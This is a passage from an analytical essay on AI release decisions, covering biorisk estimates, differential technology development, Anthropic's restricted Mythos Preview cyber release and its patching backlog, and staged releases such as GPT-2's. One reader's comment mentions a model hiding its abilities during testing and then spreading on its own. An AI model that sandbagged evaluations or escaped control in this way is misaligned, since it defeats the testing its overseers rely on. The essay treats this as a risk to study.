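Other estimates of the biological risk differ widely. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, multiplies six inputs for attacks by individuals or very small groups:

1. how many people there are with a given level of training
2. what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory
3. what share the authorities would stop
4. what share would try in a given year
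5. how often an attack would grow into an epidemic
6. how many people an epidemic would kill

Righetti assumes that AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps attackers with planning. The yearly chance of an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000. The increase of 12,000 deaths is about an eighth of Greenblatt's figure. Median answers from six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work imply an increase of 6,000.

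Part of the gap between Righetti's and Greenblatt's estimates may come from the kind of average used. Righetti's 14,000 is a median, with a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000. Expected net benefit requires the mean, which is much higher than the median in such a lopsided range. If the estimates follow a lognormal curve, as quantities with a long upper tail often do, the mean increase is about 50,000 deaths, or half of Greenblatt's figure. The value placed on a life matters about as much. Righetti converts 12,000 deaths into roughly $100 billion, the level of "severe harm" in OpenAI's safety policy, while Greenblatt uses a lower value per life and reaches the same sum at 100,000 deaths.

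The number of people who would attempt an attack is probably the hardest input to estimate. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare, which suggests that willingness to attack is rarer than the knowledge needed to do it. A commenter on Greenblatt's post argued similarly that terrorists have many cheap ways to do great damage and seldom use them. Greenblatt replied that a few slightly competent attempts would be enough for the low probabilities he had in mind, and that one widely reported attack could inspire others.

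Forecasters mostly lowered their estimates of the chance of a major outbreak slightly after seeing the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which chatbots gave novices no significant advantage on the main measure. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they also thought the chance would be only twice as high if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. In an earlier survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities.

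Critics also questioned the benefit. One reader had found little sign that safety researchers used the largest open models of the time, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and had mostly seen them use much smaller ones. If so, companies could publish only small models with little loss to research. The reply was that researchers do use models with 70 billion parameters, which can come close to the frontier. Another reader feared that a dangerous model might hide its abilities during testing, leading a company to publish it by mistake, and then spread on its own. In that case, publishing the model would increase takeover risk instead of reducing it.

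A third reader compared the 100,000 deaths with the roughly 2.4 million that epidemics would cause in an average year at the rate since 1900, and calculated an increase of about 4%. The percentage makes the increase seem small, but it is still 100,000 deaths. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating added risk in absolute terms because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

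The choice of baseline changed the result more than any of these disputes. When OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the model did about as well on biological tests as leading open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. In *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model*, Greenblatt estimated that the release would cause about 2,000 deaths in expectation, a fiftieth of his earlier figure, and tentatively supported the release. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Some readers thought even this estimate was too high because the model seemed much weaker in practice than on tests. Greenblatt warned that the total risk from models at this level matters more than the comparison with rivals if companies are to avoid a race to the bottom.

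Developers still rely on comparisons with rival models. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection describes a trial in which ten people used its model Beam and ten used a rival, Kimi K3, to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Reflection used the result as one input in judging Beam's marginal risk. It acknowledges that the sample was small and the result not statistically significant, yet concludes that neither model gives novices material help. Reflection would have needed a third group, working without AI, to establish that.

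## Deciding what should come first: protective uses and defenders' access

A company can choose who gets a capability first. If hospitals repair their software before criminals have a tool that finds its flaws, the tool will do less harm once criminals get it. When people compare releases using expected net benefit or a similar rule, they usually assume that everyone who will ever use the capability gets it on the same day.

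### Differential technology development

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this idea differential technological development. He argued that nobody can reliably prevent a technology with large commercial potential, especially one that needs no rare materials or big factories, but that people can influence how quickly different technologies arrive, and sometimes in what order. He proposed delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the dangers of others. In biology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and protective gear while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

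Bostrom wanted defenses in place before many independent powers had the means to attack, because a technology that many people share is very hard to contain. He considered a development neutral for security if it helps attack and defense equally. A model that finds software flaws looks neutral, but it becomes protective for a while if programmers have it before thieves do.

Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, connects this to Bostrom's technology completion conjecture, which holds that people will eventually obtain every important capability that is possible, unless research effectively stops. Even if that is true, the order can matter a great deal. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long-range sea voyages, and he thinks that if they had come first, they would have prevented massive pandemics in the Americas.

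*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into advice for research funders and regulators. It distinguishes three kinds of technology that reduce risk. The historical examples in the table are Sandberg's, and the last column applies each kind to a service that copies voices.

| Kind | How it reduces risk | Historical example | For a voice-copying service |
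|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | It changes the risky technology | Coded locks on nuclear weapons | The service copies a voice only with its owner's consent |
| Defensive | It protects people without changing the risky technology | Seat belts | Banks stop accepting a voice as proof of identity |
| Substitute | It provides a similar benefit at less risk | Clean energy in place of fossil fuels | Customers choose from preset voices |

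A protective technology helps only if people use it. Sandberg mentions that the American military resented the locks on nuclear weapons, was slow to adopt them, and may have set the codes to all zeros. An assessor should therefore ask for evidence that a safeguard works in practice, not just that it exists.

Sandbrink and colleagues became more modest about the idea over time. The first version of *Differential technology development* proposed it as a principle of responsible innovation. The 2023 revision applied it to one specific risk at a time and called it "one lens" for generating options for fuller assessment. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), also changed the name. The more modest version suits release decisions better. It can suggest that defenders should get access first, but someone still has to work out whether the release is worthwhile.

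### When restrictions have worked

Defenders only get a head start if the company can keep the capability from everyone else for a while. Sandberg looked at past attempts to restrict technologies and found that they tend to work under three conditions:

- The technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, or its use is obvious.
- Few people want it.
- One authority can make the decision and enforce it.

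They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and in secret, when people have strong reasons to want it, and when many parties are involved.

Nuclear weapons meet the first condition. Governments could not keep the basic science secret, but they could restrict materials and key components. Bans on human reproductive cloning have held mainly because there is very little demand for it. In the 1990s, the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption and largely failed, since code crosses borders easily. It had more success with online gambling, where a 2006 law stopped American banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling sites. Some people still gambled, but the law prevented a large market from growing. Sandberg found no restriction that was completely effective.

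Like nuclear weapons, frontier models take expensive facilities to build. A hosted model also has a single operator who can close accounts, but published weights cross borders as easily as encryption code. Demand for models that find software flaws is strong, and rivals are building their own. A company planning to give defenders a head start should expect it to last months, not the few years that von Neumann thought secrecy could provide.

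In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) thinks Bostrom was too dismissive of imperfect bans. Locks on a house are useful even though they don't stop a determined burglar. Similarly, a head start for defenders may be enough if it delays most attackers until the repairs are done, even if it doesn't stop all of them.

Sandberg adds a reason to put more effort into protection than into restriction. Suppose ten companies could each publish a harmful model, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. The chance that at least one publishes it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. This is the unilateralist's curse, in which a single mistaken party is enough to cause the harm. A good protective project benefits from the same effect, because it needs only one willing funder. If ten funders each have an independent 10% chance of supporting it, it also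 has about a 65% chance of being funded.

### Defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, popularized a related idea outside academia. Fortune (2023) described his essay "My techno-optimism" as a response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. Buterin shares Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but worries about a few particular dangers, mostly from superintelligent AI. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) summarizes his answer as accelerating technology while favoring whatever improves people's ability to defend themselves. He calls this defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, and the "d" also stands for decentralized, democratic and differential.

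Buterin differs from Bostrom on decentralization. In a 2023 passage that Unchained quotes, Buterin complained that both sides of the AI debate had too many plans giving a small group "extreme and opaque power". Bostrom was more comfortable with unequal access. He thought even a neutral technology could be advantageous if responsible countries were developing it.

These two views can lead to opposite judgments of the same release. If a company gives a powerful security tool to fifty organizations of its choice, a follower of Bostrom may see a head start for responsible defenders, while a follower of Buterin may see fifty organizations gaining power that nobody outside can check. The company can reduce this second concern by publishing its criteria, letting people apply and allowing an outside body to review refusals, though each step takes time.

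### Is a missile shield protective?

Nielsen doubts that people can reliably tell which technologies are protective. One of his examples is Ronald Reagan's proposed shield against long-range missiles. Many analysts at the time thought it would make nuclear war more likely, even though a shield that stops incoming missiles seems defensive. A country behind a shield has less to fear from retaliation, so it may be more willing to strike first, and a nervous rival may do something rash.

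Brain-computer interfaces, which connect a person's brain directly to a machine, also divide people. Nielsen has heard some people call them obviously protective, because they might help humans keep up with advanced AI, and others call them obviously dangerous, because a company or government could use them to influence people's minds. He counts vaccines as protective overall, but even a vaccine can help an attacker who denies it to the other side. His point is that whether a technology is protective can depend on who controls it.

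Opinions about which technologies to promote also change. Bostrom's 2002 list included superintelligence and surveillance, since both might reduce many other risks. Nielsen suspects that few people would now include work on superintelligence, and he expects surveillance to increase risk by default. A funder who had followed the list for twenty years might have funded work that increased risk.

Sandberg agrees that predictions are often wrong. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. Soviet censors saw no military value in a physicist's work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, and American engineers later used his book to help design a stealth bomber. But Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger comes from a defining feature of the technology, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly enough for people to watch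 its effects. He also thinks people agree more about what makes a technology safer than about whether it is good. The missile shield is a counterexample, because people disagreed about whether it would make anyone safer.

*Beyond Defensive Technology* argues against treating "defensive" as a term of praise. Broadly defensive technologies, such as sprinklers, keep things as they are by preventing a change, detecting it or restoring the earlier situation. Whether that is good depends on what they preserve. The same security update can protect a hospital's patient records and a secret police force's files on dissidents.

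Nielsen thinks the label is often clear enough for existing technologies, such as flame-retardant building materials, but much less clear for the long-run effects of new ones. He recommends regular reassessment by independent people with different views.

A release decision is easier than the problem Nielsen describes, because the assessor can ask what one group will do with one capability over the next few months. Some ambiguity remains, though. Anthropic has discussed its restricted model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials, and a government that learns of a flaw can have it repaired or keep it for its own use. An access agreement can address this by requiring users to report the flaws they find.

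### Four questions about a capability

Anyone who claims that a release will help defenders should be able to answer four questions.

1. **Who is protected?** The people at risk are often not the people with access. Patients depend on a hospital, which depends on a software supplier, which may depend on an unpaid programmer.
2. **What product protects them?** An installed update or a new bank procedure counts, but a list of flaws does not.
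3. **How soon will it be in use?** The clock stops when people are using the protection, which may be long after someone has written it.
4. **How long until attackers have the same capability?** The estimate should cover rivals' products, open weights, leaks, and users who get around the company's safeguards.

The head start is the time from when defenders first get access to a capability until attackers have an equivalent. A protection arrives in time if it is in use before the head start ends. Average repair times can mislead. If half of all flaws take 20 days to repair and the other half take 200, the average is 110 days, which is longer than a 100-day head start, but that head start is still long enough to repair half of the flaws.

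When there are more flaws than people to repair them, another formula is more useful:

F = min(N, r × H),

where F is the number of flaws repaired during the head start, N the number reported, and r the number that people can repair per month. If programmers can repair 100 flaws a month and have five months, they will repair 500, whether the model finds 1,000 or 10,000. Finding more then helps only by letting them choose the worst flaws first. Doubling the repair rate does as much good as doubling the head start.

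### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic put the defenders-first approach into practice on a large scale. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on April 7 a new general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the company did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic believed the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. The model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had been in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD for 27 years.

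Anthropic gave access to the model to launch partners including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to security organizations for open-source software, which anyone can use and inspect for free and which is largely maintained by volunteers. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the policy institute IAPS, calls this a "differential access program".

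Britain's AI Security Institute also tested the model and reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that it was a step up from earlier frontier models, with significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

### What the partners found and fixed

Anthropic published early results on May 22 in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). The roughly 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model.

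Mozilla's result is the most useful of these because it includes the repairs. Mozilla owns the code and can send updates directly to its users. Anthropic did not say how many of the partners' 10,000 flaws they had fixed. It also withheld most of the details, so outsiders can't yet check the total. Publishing them before users have updates would help attackers.

More evidence is available about open-source software because Anthropic scanned over 1,000 projects itself. Scanning projects and reporting the flaws is a separate release option from giving partners the model, since maintainers don't need access to it to receive the reports. By May 22, Mythos Preview had flagged 6,202 possible flaws that it rated high or critical. Of the 1,752 that security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic, had checked, about 91% were real, and 62% were both real and as serious as the model had estimated.

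Maintainers, the people responsible for each project, had patched only 75 of the estimated 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Some asked the company to report more slowly because they couldn't keep up. They were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-generated reports from other people.

Anthropic's public dashboard, which tracks open-source flaws of every severity, shows the gap growing. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the figures for May 22, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November 2.

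| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws patched doubled, but the number left unpatched tripled. Maintainers patched 532 more flaws in 164 days, just under 100 a month. At that rate, clearing the November backlog would take almost four years even if Anthropic reported nothing new. The model had found 37,966 possible flaws in all, according to the dashboard, and outside firms had confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 they had reviewed. Only 1,862 had reached maintainers after such a review. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 directly, some of which may be false alarms.

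These figures probably make the repair effort look somewhat worse than it was. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and they may reasonably decide that some real flaws aren't worth fixing. But a patch counts as soon as the maintainer releases it, even if hardly anyone has installed it.

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) examined the records about five months after the launch and found further problems. Where both ratings were available, Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that serious. In 18 cases, somebody had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it. Anthropic's dashboard also showed 421 patched flaws, but its detailed ledger showed 202. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but he used Anthropic's own records and still describes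 AI as an extremely useful tool for this work.

### How much of this was due to the new model

The partners might have found many of these flaws without Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and considered the ability to find a flaw separately from the ability to turn a known flaw into a working attack.

Mythos Preview was clearly better at building attacks. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure this skill, and estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend (plausibly three to thirteen). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were about equal, partly because early comparisons used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview.

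The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organizations rose to 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the organizations were also spending far more on the search, helped by Anthropic's credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The startup AISLE says even small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview.

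The model helped much less with curl, a widely used data-transfer program that other AI tools had already checked. Garrity reports that it produced five findings: three false alarms, one ordinary bug, and one real vulnerability, which Epoch AI describes as low in severity. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that the new model was better at finding flaws than earlier tools.

Defenders mostly need to find and fix flaws, and older public models could already help them do that. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security product using the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7, customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in their own code. This weakens the claimed benefit more than it weakens the case for restricting access, because the larger improvement was in building attacks, which a criminal needs to do after finding a flaw. That ability also has some defensive value, because a model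 that can demonstrate a flaw is less likely to raise a false alarm, so people waste less time checking its reports.

A company could settle much of this before its next restricted release by giving an older public model the same budget and code as the new one, then counting how many more confirmed flaws the new model finds. If it finds few more, the money might be better spent on paying people to write patches.

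### From fifty partners to general release

On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced an expansion to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months. It said that offering such abilities safely to everyone would require strong safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

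One week later, on June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards. Anthropic may have finished the safeguards in that week, or it may have judged its existing ones good enough for this model. An assessor would want to know which, and what tests supported the decision, because it determined when the defenders' head start ended.

On June 12, soon after the public release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards for vetted users. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) explains that Anthropic suspended both models for all customers to make sure it complied, although the order did not require a general shutdown. Defenders who relied on Mythos 5 lost access to it. An organization that depends on a hosted model for security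 work needs a plan for losing access.

### Was the head start long enough?

The length of the head start depends on which event ended it.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since first access |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic announces access for about 50 partners | 0 |
| June 2 | It announces about 150 more organizations | 56 |
| June 9 | It releases Fable 5 to everyone, with safeguards | 63 |
| September | An open-weight model has similar abilities | About 150 to 175 |

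If attackers could easily get around Fable 5's safeguards, the first partners had a head start of only 63 days. Anthropic reported that maintainers took an average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw. By convention, researchers then wait about 45 more days before publishing the details, so that users have time to install the update. Together these steps take about 59 days, so for a flaw reported on April 7 they would have finished four days before the head start ended, but for one reported a week later they would have finished too late. Some partners had more time because they had used the model for several weeks before the announcement.

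The two-week average is probably too low, though. In May it could only include flaws that maintainers had already fixed, which tend to be the easy ones. Most of the 530 serious flaws were still unfixed.

Fasano and colleagues estimate that the open-weight GLM-5.3 caught up in September, so the head start lasted five months if the safeguards held. That was ample for a company like Mozilla but far too short for open-source maintainers, who could patch only about 500 flaws at their average rate. It was also shorter than Anthropic had expected. The company had predicted six to twelve months, but GLM-5.3 arrived about three months after that prediction.

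The organizations that joined in June had even less time, with access only a week before the general release and about three or four months before the open-weight model. They came from industries such as power, water and healthcare, which Anthropic admitted were poorly represented in the first group. Hospitals and water companies also tend to depend on software from outside suppliers, so many would have had to wait for those suppliers to patch it.

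Even so, giving the first partners a head start was probably worthwhile, because otherwise they would have been looking for the same flaws at the same time as everyone else who had the model. Repair was the weak point, as Anthropic acknowledged in May. Its credits for running the model were worth up to 25 times its donations to open-source security groups. That ratio overstates the imbalance between support for finding flaws and support for fixing them, since partners could also use the model to write patches, but a volunteer still has to read and test each patch.

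Nielsen's account of markets and safety may explain why this work is underfunded. He argues that markets are good at providing safety when customers face an immediate, visible danger, as they did when early jet airliners crashed, but much worse when the harm falls on other people or is spread thinly. A flaw in a free program may endanger millions of people who have never heard of the program and are not the maintainer's customers. A company that wants credit for protecting those people can pay for the repairs as part of the release.

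### Who was left out

Anthropic chose partners whose software many others depend on. It estimated that a major attack on most of the June group could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to protect many people while giving only a few users access, but it leaves out small organizations and the specialists who serve them. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will probably need access to the most advanced security tools, and about 200 had it by June.

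The selection also affected competition. CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and as launch partners they could use a tool that smaller rivals could not buy. Anthropic may have had to accept this to move quickly with companies it already trusted. But it harms people outside the program, and the harm grows the longer the restriction lasts.

Anthropic has since moved from selecting partners towards taking applications. By May it had started a Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals use its models without some of the usual blocks. In October it expanded the program to three levels of access and moved the Glasswing partners into the level called Specialized Access. Taking applications addresses part of Buterin's complaint, but Anthropic still decides who gets access. The company suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be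 better suited to run large security projects of this kind.

OpenAI also offers vetted access for security work, and Epoch AI counts OpenAI's Daybreak program as a further source of spending on finding flaws. A second program gives both honest and dishonest applicants somewhere else to go if one company turns them away, so the protection is only as good as the less careful company's checks. The two companies could limit this risk by agreeing on minimum checks and telling each other about accounts they close for misuse.

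### The cost of hurried repairs

Defenders who patch software in a hurry can also break it. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (Associated Press, November 2026) described failures between November 11 and 17 that affected Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. The government and the companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack or a common cause, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage. But organizations were rushing to patch flaws that AI had found, and the director of national intelligence blamed such patching for the NSA's outage.

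Some of these failures would happen anyway, because organizations have to patch quickly once attackers have an equivalent model, whether or not defenders had it first. An assessor should count only the failures that happened because the company released the capability when it did, and weigh them against the break-ins that the repairs prevented.

Slowing down is also risky, because attackers can study a published patch and target people who haven't installed it. A hospital that spends ten days testing an update is exposed during that time. Anthropic advised organizations to shorten their testing and to use protections that don't depend on any single patch, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping thorough logs. A hospital can set these up before the reports of flaws start to arrive.

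## Designing a staged release that produces evidence

A company may stage a release to give defenders a head start, but it can also do so to learn from the first users before more people get the capability. Delaying wider access in order to learn is worthwhile only if what the company learns at one stage could change the next.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI ran the best-known early staged release. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of four versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the company feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abuse on social media.

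| Month in 2019 | Size (parameters) | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The announcement |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions, to help people build detectors |
| August | 774 million | A first report on social impacts |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and the code of a detector |

OpenAI wanted time to study each model size before publishing the next. It also hoped that researchers would use the delay to work on countermeasures, and that the public would become a little more skeptical of what it reads.

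Four outside groups studied the model under agreements with OpenAI. Researchers at Cornell University tested whether people believed its writing, and a center at the Middlebury Institute looked at how extremists might use it. A group at the University of Texas examined whether software could still recognize the model's text after the model was trained further, and one at the University of Oregon studied bias.

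The Cornell study came closest to answering a question about release. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain had the model continue a New York Times article and picked the most readable three or four of every 20 attempts. Readers found the 355-million version's stories credible about 66% of the time. The two larger versions scored around 75%, statistically similar to real Times articles. In a follow-up without hand-picking, credibility rose less between the two largest versions than between the 355-million and 774-million ones. The November release therefore probably added less risk of this kind than the August one.

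The Middlebury researchers had more worrying results. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing, and it produced text that fitted each ideology. An existing detector missed most of that text. OpenAI's detector recognized ordinary output from the largest version of GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy.

OpenAI also watched forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organizing hate groups. It found discussion of misuse but no direct misuse, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues think press coverage of the announcement had prompted the discussion, so OpenAI's warning may have given some people the idea. The monitoring provided decent evidence about amateurs but weak evidence about others because, as they acknowledge, they could not see what governments or skilled criminals were doing.

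### What critics said

Solaiman wrote in 2023 that staged release had "sparked debate", though other researchers recommend it. Brown University students published their own version of GPT-2 to argue that delaying its release protected nobody. Connor Leahy of the Technical University of Munich replicated the model too, but decided against publishing after talking to other researchers. OpenAI conceded that, once it had described the model and published a small version, secrecy would not stop a motivated group from replicating the full one.

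The team that built GROVER, a model similar to GPT-2, argued that developers should release large text generators because defenders need them to detect fakes. OpenAI's results partly contradicted this. A model not designed to write text detected GPT-2's output better than a GPT-2 of the same size did. The detector had to learn from examples of the largest version's writing, but OpenAI had published those in May, six months before the weights, so others could start building detectors before the generator was released.

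*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warns that early users may not reveal every way people will use a model, and that outside auditors may worry the company will end their access if they publish unflattering results. It proposes a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access.

OpenAI's decisions between stages were also hard to check. In November, the company explained which findings had reassured it. If it had published in February which findings would stop it from releasing the next model size, outsiders could have judged whether the evidence met that standard or nine months had merely passed.

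### The case for learning from use

OpenAI later made gradual release a general policy, which it calls iterative deployment. It argues that no laboratory test can anticipate everything millions of people will try, so a company should release systems early and in limited form, correct what goes wrong, and let society adapt while the systems are still fairly weak. This argument is more persuasive for a hosted service, whose operator can see how people use the model, than it was for GPT-2, when OpenAI had to search forums for signs of misuse.

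A Utah pilot of Doctronic's AI, which renews existing prescriptions, gives the argument some support. Before the launch, the AI's recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases, according to company data cited in Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that in live use, physicians agreed with 91% of its renewal decisions. Agreement rose to 97% after a second physician's review, which suggests that doctors also differ on many of the disputed decisions. The company may not have measured agreement the same way both times, but a gap like this is a good reason to test a system on real patients before removing the doctor.

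### The economics of going gradually

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model the problem mathematically in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, a technology is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. A firm decides how widely to deploy it in each period. People learn about it "by doing", because wider use produces information, and "by waiting", because some facts emerge only with time. Wider use risks spreading something harmful, while waiting delays the benefits.

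Earlier economists had modeled one kind of learning or the other. Koh and Sanguanmoo class the 2024 model by Acemoglu and Lensman as learning by waiting and the 2023 model by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles as learning by doing. A company can learn whether criminals get around a safeguard by waiting and watching a rival that already uses it, but to learn whether patients follow its own app's advice, it has to let patients use the app. A stage plan should therefore separate the open questions that need more users from those that only need more time.

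Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, in which a regulator caps how far the firm may scale up in each period and revises the cap as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself with only the evidence it can see. The firm can choose any level below the cap without charge. They prove that no other rule, including a tax, guarantees society a better outcome in the worst case, whatever the firm privately learns and however strongly it favors risk.

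The intuition is that the firm is more willing to take risks than society, because it gets an outsized share of the gains or avoids some of the harm. If such a firm still stays below the cap, it has probably seen discouraging evidence, and society benefits from its caution. The speed limit is also the only rule that both offers this guarantee and would never give a regulator reason to abandon it later, provided the technology can take only a finite number of levels.

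The proof's most important assumption is that deployment is irreversible, meaning its level can never go down. The proof also assumes that there is only one firm, so it can't lose the market to a rival by holding back, and that the regulator can measure deployment and enforce the cap. The guarantee concerns the worst case, so another rule might do better on average.

A small invented example shows why irreversibility matters so much. A capability is equally likely to be good, adding 10 units of benefit a month at full scale, or bad, doing 30 units of harm, and the company plans 24 months ahead. If it releases the capability to everyone and can't take it back, the expected result is

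24 × (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 30) = −240.

If the company instead releases to 1% of users for three months, learns which case is true and expands only in the good case, the expected result is about +102, even if the 1% keep the capability forever. If it could release to everyone, learn the answer within a month and withdraw completely in the bad case, the expected result would be +105, slightly better than the 1% pilot. But the bad case would then cause 30 units of harm instead of about 7, so someone who cares mainly about the worst case would still choose the pilot.

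The assumption fits published weights well but is too strict for a hosted service. A company can reasonably widen access to a hosted service faster, provided it really would withdraw the service, though withdrawing it gets harder once customers depend on it.

The time between stages is also useful if people use it to build protections. Gan (2026) argues in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that extra time in developing AI that might escape human control is likewise valuable only if safety research turns it into protection.

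### Writing down a stage

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot whose stages have written conditions. The pilot covers an app from Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatment to adults based on a questionnaire and a face scan. The app can choose only from preapproved topical treatments and does not handle severe acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the stages. The table compares that account with the seven things a plan for any stage should contain.

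| Item | What to write down | The acne pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What the company doesn't know, and how the answer would change its plan | Can the AI prescribe without a doctor approving each case first? |
| Users | How many, and how the company chooses them | The first 100 patients, then up to 500, then a wider group |
| Measure of benefit | A result for users, compared with what they would have had otherwise | None among the reported targets |
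| Measure of harm | Incidents, and errors that someone caught in time | Serious adverse events and disagreement with physicians |
| Duration | Long enough for effects to appear | At least four weeks, then at least eight |
| Conditions for going on | Numbers fixed beforehand, and who decides | 95% agreement, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval |
| Conditions for withdrawal | Findings that would narrow or end access | None among the reported targets |

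Physicians' involvement decreases from stage to stage. In the first, two physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second, the app prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the third, a physician reviews only a sample. Published accounts differ on how often the later reviews happen. ABC News describes the second-stage reviews as at least weekly and the third-stage sample as 10% of each month's prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. Anyone who wants to check whether the company is following the plan needs the signed version.

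That version forms part of the state's contract with the company, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). The agreement lasts 12 months and covers only the services in the company's proposal. All parties have to sign any change to that proposal, so the company can't relax a condition on its own when it is about to fail it. The agreement also bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm. A developer that stages its own release usually has no other party who could refuse such a change, but publishing the conditions beforehand would make it embarrassing to change them.

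The missing withdrawal conditions matter because failing to meet a condition for moving to the next stage only stops expansion. If a patient has a serious reaction in the second stage, the pilot can't move to the third, but someone still has to decide whether the app should keep prescribing to its current patients. It is better to decide this before anyone is under pressure.

### What a small number of users can show

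Seeing no incidents in a small group is only limited evidence that a tool is safe. If a tool seriously harmed 1% of its users, the chance that 300 users would all escape harm would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. So a company that sees no incidents among 300 users can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, but not that it is much lower. Among ten million users, a 1% rate would mean serious harm to 100,000 people. As a rule of thumb, if there are no incidents among n users, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/n.

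| Users without an incident | Highest plausible rate | Incidents among ten million users at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |

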